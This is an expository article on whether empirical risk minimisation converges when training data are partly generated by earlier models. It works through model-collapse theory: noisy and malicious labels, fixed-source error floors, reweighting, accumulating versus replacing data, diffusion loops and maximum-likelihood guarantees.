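# Empirical risk minimisation on data partly produced by earlier models: when it converges to the truth

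## What empirical risk minimisation guarantees and what model-made data changes

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses, from a fixed set of candidate models, the one with the smallest average loss on the training data, with every example weighted equally. Averages, maximum-likelihood fits and many trained classifiers are instances of ERM. Its standing in statistics and machine learning rests on the guarantee that the chosen model converges to the truth as the number of independent examples from the true source grows, provided the set of candidates meets well-known conditions.

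Training data now often violate the assumption that every example comes from the true source. Developers of language models collect text from the public web, where earlier models wrote some of the text and nobody can reliably tell which part. Since 2023, when Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for the damage that training on model-written text can do, theorists have asked whether ERM still converges on such data. Their answers differ, largely because they make different assumptions about what the learner estimates, whether it keeps its old data, whether natural data keep arriving, and which quantity goes to infinity.

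### Loss, risk and three ways of fitting

A loss function ℓ(h, z) measures how badly a model h does on a single example z. The risk of h is its expected loss on a fresh example from the true distribution D:

L(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)], with z drawn from D.

The learner does not know D and so cannot compute the risk. What it can compute is the average loss over its n training examples, the empirical risk:

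L̂(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)].

ERM returns whichever candidate minimises L̂. These definitions come from *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook.

In mean estimation, each candidate is a number m, and the loss on an observation x is the squared error (x − m)². The average loss over the data equals (m − x̄)², where x̄ is the sample mean, plus a term that does not depend on m. It is smallest at m = x̄, so ERM with squared error gives the ordinary average. Similarly, the true risk equals (m − μ)², where μ is the true mean, plus the variance of x, so the excess risk of an estimate is its squared distance from μ.

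When the goal is to estimate a whole distribution, each candidate is a probability model P_θ, and the usual loss is the log loss, −log P_θ(x), which is large when the model assigned a low probability to the observed x. The sum of the log losses is the negative log-likelihood, so maximum likelihood is also ERM. For a Gaussian, it estimates the mean by the sample mean and the variance by the average squared deviation from the sample mean. Under log loss, the excess risk is the relative entropy between the true distribution and the model, which is zero only when the two are the same. If the true distribution is not among the candidates, some relative entropy remains however much data there is.

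A classifier assigns a label, 0 or 1, to each point x. Its loss is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its empirical risk is the share of training labels it disagrees with. ERM picks a classifier from the learner's class F that minimises this share. In the realizable case, some classifier f* in F labels every example correctly. This f* is the true concept, and the risk of any other classifier f is the probability that f(x) differs from f*(x).

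### What the classical theorems promise

When estimating a mean, the guarantee is that the average of n independent observations, each with mean μ and covariance Σ, has expectation μ and covariance Σ/n, because the variances of independent terms add. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the typical error.

Classifiers need more care because ERM searches through many candidates and may find one that fits the training data by luck. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that outputs the stored label for every training point and 0 everywhere else. It makes no mistakes on the training set, but in their example it is wrong half the time on new points. The remedy is to restrict the class of candidates before looking at the data.

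The usual standard for whether a class F is restricted enough is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. F is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough independent examples, has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a classifier with risk at most ε. The number of examples needed may depend on ε, δ and F, but the same number must suffice for every distribution D and every true concept in F.

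If a classifier in a finite class F has risk above ε, the chance that it agrees with one random example is below 1 − ε, and the chance that it agrees with all n independent examples is below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The class holds at most |F| such classifiers, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with all n examples is at most |F|·e^(−εn). Once n reaches ln(|F|/δ)/ε, that chance is at most δ, so ERM returns a classifier with risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

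Infinite classes need a different measure of size. The VC dimension d (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, thresholds on a line label everything to the left of a cut 1 and everything to the right 0. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1, so d = 1. Intervals have d = 2, and axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have d = 4. A class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite, and any ERM rule then learns it (the textbook calls this the fundamental theorem of statistical learning). In the realizable case, the number of examples needed is at most of order (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. For thresholds, 369 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

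Both guarantees assume that the examples are independent draws from the true source. This assumption lets us add the variances when estimating the mean. It also lets us multiply the probabilities of agreement for the classifier, so each new example is another chance to expose a bad candidate.

### Random flips and malicious errors

Learning theorists began to weaken this assumption in the 1980s. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied labels that each flip with probability η, independently of the other labels and of the point being labelled. In their example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers from travellers whose bags have already been searched, but the searches occasionally miss hidden goods.

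ERM survives this as long as η is below one half. A classifier with true error e disagrees with a noisy label in two situations: it is wrong and the label is right, or it is right and the label is wrong. The total probability is

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e,

which is smallest at e = 0. With 30% of labels flipped, the true concept disagrees with 30% of the data and a classifier with 10% error disagrees with 34%. The truth no longer fits perfectly, but it still fits best, and a large enough sample brings out the difference. The price is considerable. For a thousand candidate rules, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, the bound for clean data asks for about 100 examples, and Angluin and Laird's bound at η = 0.3 asks for roughly 13,000. At η = 1/2 the gap closes and the labels are coin tosses.

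The harsher model goes back to Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985). With probability η, an adversary chooses both the point and the label of an example, knowing the true concept and the learner's internal state. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (first presented in 1988), Kearns and Li proved that for almost any class, no algorithm can reach error ε unless η is below ε/(1 + ε). Their adversary arranges its errors so that two different concepts produce identical data, and the learner has to guess between them. A fixed malicious rate η therefore leaves an error of at least η/(1 − η), however much data the learner has. If one example in ten is malicious, that minimum is about 11%. Kearns and Li also showed that minimising disagreements with the sample reaches error ε when η is below ε/4 and the sample is large enough.

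### The recursive loop

Data from earlier models fit neither description. The standard way to formalise them is a loop:

1. Collect n natural examples and fit the first model by ERM.
2. Collect n new examples. Each is synthetic with probability α, meaning that the latest model produced it, and natural otherwise.
3. Add the new batch to the pool, with no record of provenance (which examples are natural and which model made the rest).
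4. Fit the next model to the whole pool by ERM, and return to step 2.

Each pass of collecting data and refitting is a round, numbered t, with the natural first batch as round 1. The synthetic share is α and the batch size is n. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop for both means and classifiers, but numbers the natural batch 0 for classifiers. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) uses it for Gaussian distributions and lets both α and n change from round to round. Much of the earlier theory fixed α at 1, so no natural data arrived after the first batch.

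Step 4 describes the "accumulate" version. In the "replace" version, the learner trains only on the newest batch. Several authors hold that the choice between the two versions determines whether the process degrades without limit.

Which part of an example can be synthetic depends on the task. In estimating a mean or a distribution, the model generates the entire synthetic example. In learning a classifier, Amin and colleagues draw every x from D, so only the label can be synthetic. The label comes from f* with probability 1 − α and from the previous classifier with probability α. The learner may keep copies of its past classifiers, but ERM does not use them.

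Amin and colleagues describe the malicious model as one extreme and random flips as an oblivious kind of noise, and note that in the loop the noise comes from the learner itself. A synthetic label is wrong only where the previous classifier was wrong. Suppose that classifier errs on 1% of points and α is 0.6. Only 0.6% of the labels in the new batch are then wrong, a rate that would hardly affect Angluin and Laird's learner. But all of them fall on the 1% of points that the classifier got wrong, and they make up 60% of the labels there. A single classifier in the class also fits all the wrong labels perfectly. Because the wrong labels are concentrated this way, ERM can keep an early mistake once α exceeds one half.

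Treating synthetic examples as malicious is too pessimistic. If an adversary controlled a share α of the data, no algorithm could achieve small error, but some methods other than ERM do converge when the data comes partly from earlier models. Earlier models are much less harmful than Valiant's adversary because they repeat only their own mistakes, which become fewer as the models improve.

### Two rounds by hand

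In a small example of the feedback, the true mean is 10, each batch has four examples, and half of every batch after the first is synthetic. The first batch is all natural and happens to run high, with values of 10, 11, 13 and 14 and an average of 12. Each later batch has two natural examples, 9 and 11, which average exactly 10, and two synthetic ones placed evenly on either side of the current estimate. The later draws therefore add no sampling error, which isolates the effect of the feedback.

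| Round | Natural examples | Synthetic examples | Pooled mean | Pooled mean if every later example were natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 11, 13, 14 | none | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9, 11 | 11, 13 | 11.5 | 11 |
| 3 | 9, 11 | 10.5, 12.5 | 11.25 | 10.67 |

Two rounds of retraining reduce the error from 2 to 1.25, whereas natural data would have reduced it to 0.67. The synthetic examples add part of the first batch's sampling error back into the pool as if it were new evidence, and they provide no new information about the true mean.

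The same calculation gives the general rule. Before round t the pool holds t − 1 batches, whose average is off by e. The new batch is off by αe on average, since only its synthetic part inherits the error. The refitted mean is therefore off by e·(t − 1 + α)/t. For α = 1/2 the factor multiplying e is 0.75 in round 2 and 0.83 in round 3, as in the table. For α = 0 it is (t − 1)/t, and for α = 1 it is 1, so the old error never shrinks.

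Real draws also bring new noise. Write V for the variance of that noise in one batch's average and Y_t for the estimate after round t. Amin and colleagues show that

Var(Y_t) = ((t − 1 + α)/t)² · Var(Y_{t−1}) + V/t².

If Var(Y₁) = V, the variance after rounds 2 and 3 is 0.81V and 0.68V for a half-synthetic stream, 0.50V and 0.33V for an all-natural stream, and 1.25V and 1.36V for an all-synthetic stream. The all-synthetic results are worse than stopping after the first batch. The estimate is unbiased in all three cases, so its errors average out to zero over many repetitions of the entire loop. But a single run does not benefit from this averaging, and its estimate continues to depend on its first draw.

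The recursion simplifies by treating V as the same in every round. In Turgeman and Tirer's Gaussian version, the learner also refits the covariance, and the first fit is too small on average, at (n − 1)/n times the true Σ. With four initial examples, the first synthetic points would have on average three quarters of the true variance.

### Many rounds or large batches

Here, "ERM converges" can mean that the error vanishes as the number of rounds t grows with the batch size n fixed, or as n grows with t fixed. The distinction doesn't matter with purely natural data. The variance of the mean after t rounds is Σ/(nt), which depends on n and t only through the total number of examples, so the error goes to zero in either limit.

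With synthetic data, the same procedure can be consistent in the large-batch limit and inconsistent in the many-rounds limit. In the mean example with α = 1 and the noise at its natural level, V = Σ/n, the variance after three rounds is 1.36·Σ/n. Larger batches can make this arbitrarily small, but each additional round adds a little variance, so the total never falls below the Σ/n of the first batch.

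Amin and colleagues want a learner whose expected risk tends to zero over many rounds, as t → ∞ with the batch size n fixed. Their negative result for classifiers also concerns fixed n. The permanent error they prove is a constant divided by 8n, so it shrinks as the batches get larger. The distribution used in the proof also changes with n, so the theorem does not give one fixed problem on which ERM fails at every batch size.

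Barzilai and Shamir proved in 2025 that repeated maximum likelihood stays close to the truth when the learner accumulates its data. Turgeman and Tirer note that, for a given n, this bound holds only up to a finite number of rounds that depends on n, so it leaves open what happens at fixed n as t → ∞. The bound may be enough for someone who expects a few model generations, each trained on a very large batch, but it does not establish whether the effect of the feedback eventually disappears.

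## The case that any fixed synthetic share leaves a permanent error

A simple argument suggests that adding data, whether through more rounds or larger batches, cannot help. Suppose the synthetic examples come from a source that never changes, such as one old model, and always make up the same share p of the training set. As the set grows, the ratio of wrong examples to right ones stays the same.

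For a mean, let the natural data average μ and the source average m. The sample mean then converges to

(1 − p)μ + pm,

so its error tends to p(m − μ), an expression that does not contain n. In the earlier example, with a true mean of 10 and a first estimate of 12, the synthetic examples followed the estimate down. If the first model instead goes on supplying half the data at a mean of 12, the average settles at 11.

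The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for these two means when both sources have a standard deviation of 2 and exactly a share p of the n examples is synthetic. The mean squared error is then 4/n + 4p².

| Synthetic share p | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.201 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.283 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
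| 50% | 1.020 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A 1% synthetic share makes almost no difference to the error with 100 examples, but with a million it makes the error ten times what natural data would give. Most of those million examples do not help reduce the error.

ERM converges here to the model with the smallest risk on the mixture, which is (1 − p) times the natural risk plus p times the synthetic risk. Random label flips left that minimum at the true concept, but a fixed synthetic source moves it away, so ERM converges to the wrong model.

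Other learning methods face this problem too, because two different truths can produce identical data, as with Kearns and Li's adversary. At p = 1/2, a natural mean of 10 and a source mean of 12 give the same stream as a natural mean of 12 and a source mean of 10, so only provenance or outside knowledge can show which is true. At other shares, a learner could in principle separate the two distributions if it knew p and knew that both were Gaussian. If it knew neither, more data would only make its estimate of the mixture more precise.

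### The same floor in regression

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025; first posted October 2024) turns this argument into a theorem about linear regression, which predicts a number y from a list x of d features. Natural labels follow y = x·w₁ plus noise, and synthetic labels follow y = x·w₂ plus noise. The features have the same Gaussian distribution in both sources, with covariance Σ, so the sources differ only in how their labels are generated. With plentiful data, least squares converges to w₁ + pδ, where δ = w₂ − w₁ is the mismatch between the sources. This is the same weighted average as in the mean example.

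The theorem covers ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the average squared error and so pulls the weights towards zero. Letting λ go to zero recovers plain ERM. The mismatch δ is random, with mean zero and covariance Δ, and independent of w₁. The quality of the synthetic data is then the average squared difference between the two sources' labels, before noise:

c² = tr(ΣΔ).

Smaller values are better, and zero means the source labels perfectly. The paper's formal definition also divides by d, but its later formulas use the undivided quantity. The number of examples n and features d go to infinity together, with d/n tending to a constant φ.

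In this limit the test error on natural data is B + V + ζ. The bias B comes from the penalty and the variance V from noise in the labels, and a learner with only natural data would have both. The extra term ζ comes from the mismatch, and it vanishes when Δ = 0. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features of variance 1, no penalty and more examples than features, B is zero and the test error is

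σ²·φ/(1 − φ) + c²·[p² + p(1 − p)·φ/(1 − φ)],

where σ² is the variance of the label noise.

More data shrinks only one of the two terms in the bracket. Relative to the compromise rule w₁ + pδ, natural labels are off by −p(x·δ) and synthetic ones by (1 − p)(x·δ). These deviations average to zero and have variance p(1 − p)c², so they act as extra label noise, which averages out at the usual rate as data accumulate. The compromise rule itself is wrong by p(x·δ), which contributes p²c². As the amount of data grows relative to the dimension, φ tends to zero and only p²c² remains. Dohmatob and colleagues write this limit as p² tr Δ, which equals p²c² when Σ is the identity matrix.

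They call this levelling-off "strong model collapse", meaning that the error stops falling as the data grow, at a level above what natural data would reach. The term does not refer to a decline from one generation to the next, and the theorem needs only a single fit. They also define synthetic data very broadly, as any training data whose distribution differs from the natural one, so data labelled by careless human annotators would count.

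The permanent error also appears when the regression is fitted by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little after each example, instead of being solved exactly. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) analyses a version of SGD that uses every example once. When natural and synthetic examples arrive in random order, the paper's upper and lower bounds on the error both converge to a floor of order p² times the squared mismatch. This holds for any given δ, without averaging over random ones.

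### Why the floor can be low

The abstract of *Strong Model Collapse* warns that a synthetic fraction "as little as 1 per 1000" can be enough to cause collapse. This is correct in the limit of infinite data, because p²c² is positive whenever p and c are, but the limit doesn't determine how much the synthetic data matters at a given sample size.

If there are 100 features and σ² = c² = 1, so that the source's labels are off by as much as the noise, a synthetic share of p = 1% gives a floor of 0.0001. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives an error of about 0.0103, against 0.0101 for natural data, a difference that few experiments would detect. With a million examples, the mixture has twice the error of natural data, and with a hundred million, about a hundred times. In general, the floor equals the ordinary error from noise when n/d reaches about σ²/(p²c²), which here is 10,000 examples per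 feature for a 1% share and a million for a 0.1% share.

The quality of the source matters as much as its share. If the source is an earlier regression fitted to n₀ natural examples, c² is that regression's error, about σ²d/n₀. The floor is then p²σ²d/n₀, the error a learner would get from n₀/p² purely natural examples. If such a model labelled 10% of a corpus, adding more examples therefore stops being useful at about a hundred times the size of the old model's training set. Dohmatob and colleagues also describe a source at the end of a chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before. The errors of the chain add up in δ, so c² grows with the chain's length.

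The floor also depends on the loss function. Under squared error, ERM averages the two sources, whereas under zero-one loss it follows the majority label. Suppose that the points come from the true distribution D, a fixed old classifier h labels a share p of them, and the true concept f* labels the rest. Where h and f* disagree, f* has an error rate of p and h has an error rate of 1 − p. For any p below one half, f* therefore has the lowest risk on the mixture, and ERM over a class with finite VC dimension converges to it as n grows, so a 1% share leaves no permanent error. The claim that *any* fixed share leaves a permanent error holds for means and regression but fails for classifiers in the realizable case.

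### Reweighting the sources

An obvious remedy is to give the synthetic examples less weight. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu had proposed a scheme of this kind in 2024, in which the learner minimises

(1 − a) × (average loss on natural data) + a × (average loss on synthetic data).

Reweighting requires the learner to know which examples are synthetic and to choose their share a of the total weight. Setting a = p gives ordinary ERM. The fit now converges to w₁ + aδ, so the error floor is a²c². (The formula printed in *Strong Model Collapse* has an extra factor of p², which cannot be right because it would not reproduce the paper's theorem at a = p.) Any weight that stays above zero leaves some error, and Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that reweighting does not prevent model collapse. In their simulation with 10,000 natural examples and 100 features, the best weight was close to zero, which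 effectively discards the synthetic data.

That conclusion is fair for a constant weight, but a learner that knows which examples are synthetic can lower the weight a as natural data accumulate. When synthetic examples are plentiful, the test error is roughly a²c² + (1 − a)²v, where v = σ²d/n₁ is the error from n₁ natural examples alone. The best weight is v/(v + c²). If v and c² are both 0.1, this weight is one half and halves the error to 0.05. When more natural data reduce v to 0.001, the best weight is about 1%, and using it lowers the error by only about 1% compared with natural data alone. So a biased source can be very helpful to a learner with few natural examples, and a learner that keeps adjusting the weight is not left with a permanent error.

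Ordering the data can also remove the permanent error. Li and Zou analysed SGD that goes through all the synthetic examples first and all the natural ones afterwards. Its error tends to zero even though the source is fixed and p never changes. The synthetic stage only determines where the natural stage starts, and each natural update shrinks the remaining mismatch. If the source is good enough, the synthetic stage provides a better starting point, but it doesn't reduce the noise in the natural stage. ERM on the pooled data can't benefit from this method because it ignores order, and sorting the examples also requires knowing which ones are synthetic.

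### Larger models

To study model size, Dohmatob and colleagues use a random matrix to turn the features into m new ones, and fit only the m weights on those. This is a common simplified stand-in for a neural network of width m. The test error again splits into B + V + ζ, and the first part of ζ still grows with p², multiplied by a factor that depends on model size.

The paper's simulations used 600 original features and 500 training examples, of which 50, 200 or 400 were synthetic. With 50 high-quality synthetic examples, the largest models did best. When the quality was low, models of intermediate size did better, and very small models were never best. The theory also has a turning point at m = n, the interpolation threshold, where the model first has enough weights to fit every training example exactly. Without a penalty, all three terms grow without bound there. Beyond this threshold,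 larger models can reduce the damage but not remove it. The paper reports broadly similar trends in small neural networks.

Li and Zou's version shows more clearly why a larger model can do worse. A model with few parameters cannot represent every difference between the two sources, so it cannot learn all of the synthetic source's mistakes. In their setup the floor is of order p²(1 − D^(1−b)), where D is the number of parameters and b > 1 describes how quickly the mismatch fades along the less important directions of the data. For b = 2 the factor in brackets is 0.9 at ten parameters and 0.99 at a hundred, so most of the harm from size comes while D is still small. The floor never rises above order p². A larger model also fits the natural rule better, so its total error may still be lower.

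### When the source is the learner itself

All of these floors depend on the assumption that c² is constant. In the recursive loop, c² is the error of the learner's own last model, so it falls whenever the learner improves.

Dohmatob and colleagues work out a case of this themselves. In each round their learner fits a mixture with synthetic share p, and then its new model relabels the synthetic examples for the next round. With plentiful data the errors follow, approximately,

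c²(next) = E + p²·c²(last), with E = σ²d/n.

Suppose p = 1/2, E = 0.01 and the first source has c² = 1. The error is 0.26 after one round, then 0.075, 0.029 and 0.017 after the next three, and it approaches a limit of E/(1 − p²), or about 0.013. If the original source had kept supplying the labels, the error would have stayed at 0.26, because every round would include the same p²c² term. Here each new model supplies the labels for the next round, so the error carried over from earlier rounds is multiplied by p² each time and shrinks.

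The limit E/(1 − p²) goes to zero as n grows, provided the number of rounds grows too (on the order of log(n/d) is enough). At fixed n, more rounds do not bring it to zero, because each fit uses only n examples. As p approaches 1, the shrinkage disappears and the error after t rounds is about c² + tE, where c² is the error of the first source, so the error grows without limit as t increases. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) likewise finds that fresh natural data in the mix can prevent collapse in regressions with more parameters than examples. Turgeman and Tirer prove that learners that accumulate their data converge over many rounds at any fixed synthetic share below 1, when the source is the current model.

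The theorem of *Strong Model Collapse* therefore does not contradict the convergence results for the loop. Which applies depends on where the synthetic examples come from. The fixed-source theorem applies when a learner draws larger and larger samples from an archive partly filled by one old model, or from a stream to which an outdated model keeps contributing at a steady rate. But if the old model stops contributing and all new data are natural, its share of the data and the error it causes both fall in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of ordinary sampling error.

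Web text is likely to be a mixture of these cases, since a developer's new data can contain output from its own latest model, from its older ones and from other companies' models. The mean example shows how they interact. Let an old model with mean m supply a share p of every new batch and the learner's own last model a share α, with natural data making up the rest. Over many rounds, an accumulating learner's error tends on average to

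p(m − μ)/(1 − α).

With m − μ = 2, p = 10% and α = 50%, this floor is 0.4. Replacing the learner's own output with natural data would lower it to 0.2. Filtering out that output without replacing it would not lower the floor, because the old model would then supply 20% of the remaining data.

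## The case that keeping earlier data is enough

The floor in the last example comes from an old model that keeps supplying data. Without such a model, all the synthetic examples come from the learner's own fits, and the outcome depends mostly on what the learner does with its earlier data. Several theorists argue that model collapse, meaning error that grows without limit over successive rounds, happens because learners discard those data. They claim that a learner that keeps everything avoids collapse even if no natural examples arrive after the first batch. This is true for means and for many smooth families of distributions, though the error stops growing without vanishing. But it is false for some families that maximum likelihood learns well from natural data.

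### Discarding the old data

Under replacement with α = 1, every batch after the first comes entirely from the last fitted model. Suppose the learner knows the covariance Σ and estimates only the mean. The average of each new batch is the previous estimate plus sampling noise ξ_t with covariance Σ/n, so

Y_t = Y_{t−1} + ξ_t and Var(Y_t) = tΣ/n.

The estimate follows a random walk with no tendency to return to the true value, and after 100 rounds its typical error is ten times that of the first model.

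If the learner refits the covariance as well, the factor (n − 1)/n by which each fit is too small compounds, and the steps get shorter. The variance of the estimated mean is then

Σ·[1 − ((n − 1)/n)^t],

which is close to tΣ/n while t is much smaller than n, but levels off at Σ. In the end the fitted distribution has shrunk to a point, and that point is typically as far from the true mean as a single natural example would be.

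Shumailov and colleagues analysed this fully synthetic loop in *Nature* in 2024, and much of the alarm about model collapse goes back to their work. Dey and Donoho (2024) point out in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* that part of the result was already known. Awan and Cai showed in 2020 that an estimate from one generation of synthetic data has twice the variance of an estimate from the natural data, which is the step from t = 1 to t = 2.

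Word frequencies drift in the same way. Suppose each model is a table of the word frequencies in its training batch. A word's expected frequency in the next batch equals its current frequency, so the sequence of frequencies is a martingale (a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is its present value). A martingale confined between 0 and 1 must converge. This one can converge only to 0 or 1, because at any frequency in between the next draw moves it again, so eventually only one word is left. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) uses martingale convergence to prove collapse for more general replacement loops.

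A word can take many rounds of recursive training to disappear. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that a word that occurs λ times in the natural data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word that occurred 100 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds, but the guarantee falls to 1% for a word that occurred once.

Now suppose that each new batch is partly natural, but the learner still trains only on the newest one. Only the synthetic share α inherits the last error, so with e_t for the error Y_t − μ,

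e_t = α·e_{t−1} + ξ_t and Var(Y_t) = α²·Var(Y_{t−1}) + Σ/n.

Dohmatob and colleagues' relabelled regressions followed the same recursion, with E in place of Σ/n, so the variance likewise settles at

Σ/(n(1 − α²)).

The limit is 1.33·Σ/n for α = 0.5 and 5.26·Σ/n for α = 0.9, assuming each batch contains exactly αn synthetic examples. If that number is random, there is a little more noise. Borkar calls the outcome of such loops "degeneration", to distinguish it from collapse.

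This learner would do worse if it could recognise and delete the synthetic examples, because the latest model's output is the only information that a replacement loop keeps about its earlier natural batches. Training on the (1 − α)n natural examples alone gives a variance of Σ/(n(1 − α)), which is 2·Σ/n for α = 0.5 and 10·Σ/n for α = 0.9. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies the same loop for Gaussian data with an adjustable weight on the natural examples.

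### Where diffusion models settle

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, settle in a similar way. A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from data in small steps, and generates a sample by applying those steps to pure noise. In practice the sampler stops at a small time t₀ before the end, because the learned corrections become unstable there, so every sample keeps a little noise. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows that this leftover noise alone moves a replacement loop away from the truth, even if each model learns its training distribution perfectly.

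Each round in their loop mixes a share α of the last model's output with fresh natural data and trains on the mixture alone. The loop converges to a unique distribution,

(1 − α)·[P₁ + αP₂ + α²P₃ + …],

where P_k is the true distribution after k passes through the sampler, each of which shrinks the data slightly towards zero and adds noise. At α = 0.5, half of this limit has been through one model and a quarter through two. At α = 0.9, the average number of passes is ten.

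The loop distorts fine structure most. For example, if the data has two peaks at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and t₀ = 0.5, then by the paper's formula the peaks remain separate in P₁, P₂ and P₃ and merge from P₄ onwards. The components that still show both peaks make up 88% of the limit at α = 0.5 but only 27% at α = 0.9. The loop approaches the limit quickly, with its distance from it falling by a factor of at least 0.55 per round at α = 0.5 and 0.74 at α = 0.9. If t₀ shrinks to zero over the rounds, a perfect learner returns to the true distribution.

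Real models also make learning errors, which *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses. When the errors are small and have a finite sum over all rounds, the divergence from the truth is, up to constants and a bias term, a weighted sum of past errors. An error made m rounds ago has weight α^(2m), the same factor by which old noise shrinks in the variance of the mean. After ten rounds, 12% of an error remains at α = 0.9 and about a millionth at α = 0.5. If the errors never fall below some positive level, the divergence does not go to zero.

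### Keeping everything

An accumulating learner with no new natural data behaves quite differently from one that replaces. With α = 1 the old error never shrinks, as the recursion for the pooled mean showed, but each round adds only a fraction 1/t of the new noise:

Y_t = Y_{t−1} + ξ_t/t.

This is still a random walk, but with shrinking steps. Their variances are Σ/n divided by 1, 4, 9 and so on, so

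Var(Y_t) = (Σ/n)·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²).

The infinite sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. The typical error therefore never exceeds the first model's by more than 28%, even though the natural share of the pool, 1/t, goes to zero.

The table compares the workflows for a learner that knows Σ. The entries are variances in units of Σ/n.

| Workflow | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, all synthetic | 10 | 100 | none |
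| Replace, all synthetic, tn examples in round t | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
| Replace, 90% synthetic | 4.62 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Replace, 50% synthetic | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Accumulate, all synthetic after round 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Accumulate, all natural | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |

The second row comes from an idea in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), in which Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the π²/6 bound for linear regression. An accumulating learner has more data in each round than a replacing one, which might explain its advantage, so they gave the replacing learner just as many examples, all from the latest model. Step t then has variance Σ/(tn). Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like the logarithm of t, the extra data slow the growth of the total variance but do not stop it. *Context Collapse* (2026) adds that in linear regression, the error of a replacing learner diverges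 with probability one, not just on average over many runs, and that accumulation prevents this with probability one.

The variance is bounded but still rises in every round. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds the same at a fixed batch size, where the risk eventually rises with each round and tends to a positive limit of at most 1 + π²/6 times the initial risk. Only new natural data can bring the error down to zero, and Turgeman and Tirer analyse that case.

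Dey and Donoho show that the factors t for replacement and 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/t² for accumulation apply beyond means. Their theorem covers exponential families, which include the normal, binomial, Poisson and gamma distributions, and regressions built on them, such as logistic regression. In the regressions, the inputs always come from the same known distribution, and the models generate only the outputs. In large samples, the estimator has to behave like an average of separate contributions from each example, as the sample median and most maximum-likelihood estimates do.

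The proof uses an idea from the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Each fitted model differs from the truth by an amount of order 1/√n, which is so small that no test can distinguish n examples generated by the model from n natural ones with certainty, however large n is. Dey and Donoho can therefore work out the joint distribution of all the estimates as if every example were natural, and then correct for the small shifts. They show that after any number of rounds, an accumulating learner is at least as accurate as one trained on 61% of the original natural batch.

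They also simulated a workflow that takes less compute, in which the learner keeps all its data but trains each round on a random sample of n examples from the pool. Over 100 rounds the variance rose above that of full accumulation and seemed to level off, although they could not tell whether it was still rising slowly. For a mean with large n, it does level off. Each synthetic batch carries the subsample's noise as well as its own, so round t changes the pool's average by an amount with variance up to 2Σ/(nt²), and these variances have a finite sum. The variance of the estimate settles at (π²/2 − 2)·Σ/n, or about 2.93·Σ/n.

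### A theorem for maximum likelihood

Dey and Donoho let n → ∞ with the number of rounds fixed. The natural share of the pool then stays constant as n grows, so the theorem does not establish how large a batch must be for a loop of a thousand rounds. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) answer that question for maximum likelihood in *When Models Don't Collapse*. Their learner accumulates data with α = 1, and its natural batch comes from a distribution with parameter θ*.

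Their assumptions are close to those that statisticians have used since the 1940s to prove that maximum likelihood works on natural data:

- θ* lies inside the parameter space and not on its edge, different parameters give different distributions, and all the distributions give positive density to the same set of points.
- The log-likelihood log p_θ(x) has three continuous derivatives in θ. Near θ*, the first has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the second and third stay below fixed constants for every x.
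- Near θ*, the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring parameters, stays above some positive λ₀ in every direction.

Under these assumptions there are constants c and C for which the following holds. If the batch size satisfies

n ≥ c·(log T + 1)²·log²(7dT/δ),

where T is the number of rounds and d the number of parameters, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fit θ_T satisfies

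‖θ_T − θ*‖ ≤ C·√(log(4d/δ)/n).

The error is of order 1/√n, as for a fit to the first batch alone, and does not depend on the number of rounds T. The required batch size n depends on T only through logarithms. With ten parameters and δ = 5%, going from ten rounds to a million requires batches about 100 times larger. The number of rounds that a batch size of n supports grows like exp(c·n^(1/4)) for some constant c > 0. The error therefore goes to zero as n → ∞ even if T grows as fast as any fixed power of n.

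The proof relies on the random walk with steps of size 1/t. The old fit maximised the likelihood of the old pool, so the old data exert no net pull on it, and only the new batch moves it. That batch comes from the old fit, so its pull averages zero given everything that went before. The pulls are therefore the increments of a martingale, like the noise in the mean. Each pull's effect on the fit is inversely proportional to the pool's size, which divides the step by t, and the variances of the steps again add up to at most π²/6 times a constant. Adding up the step lengths instead would ignore the cancellation between steps and give a bound that grows with log T.

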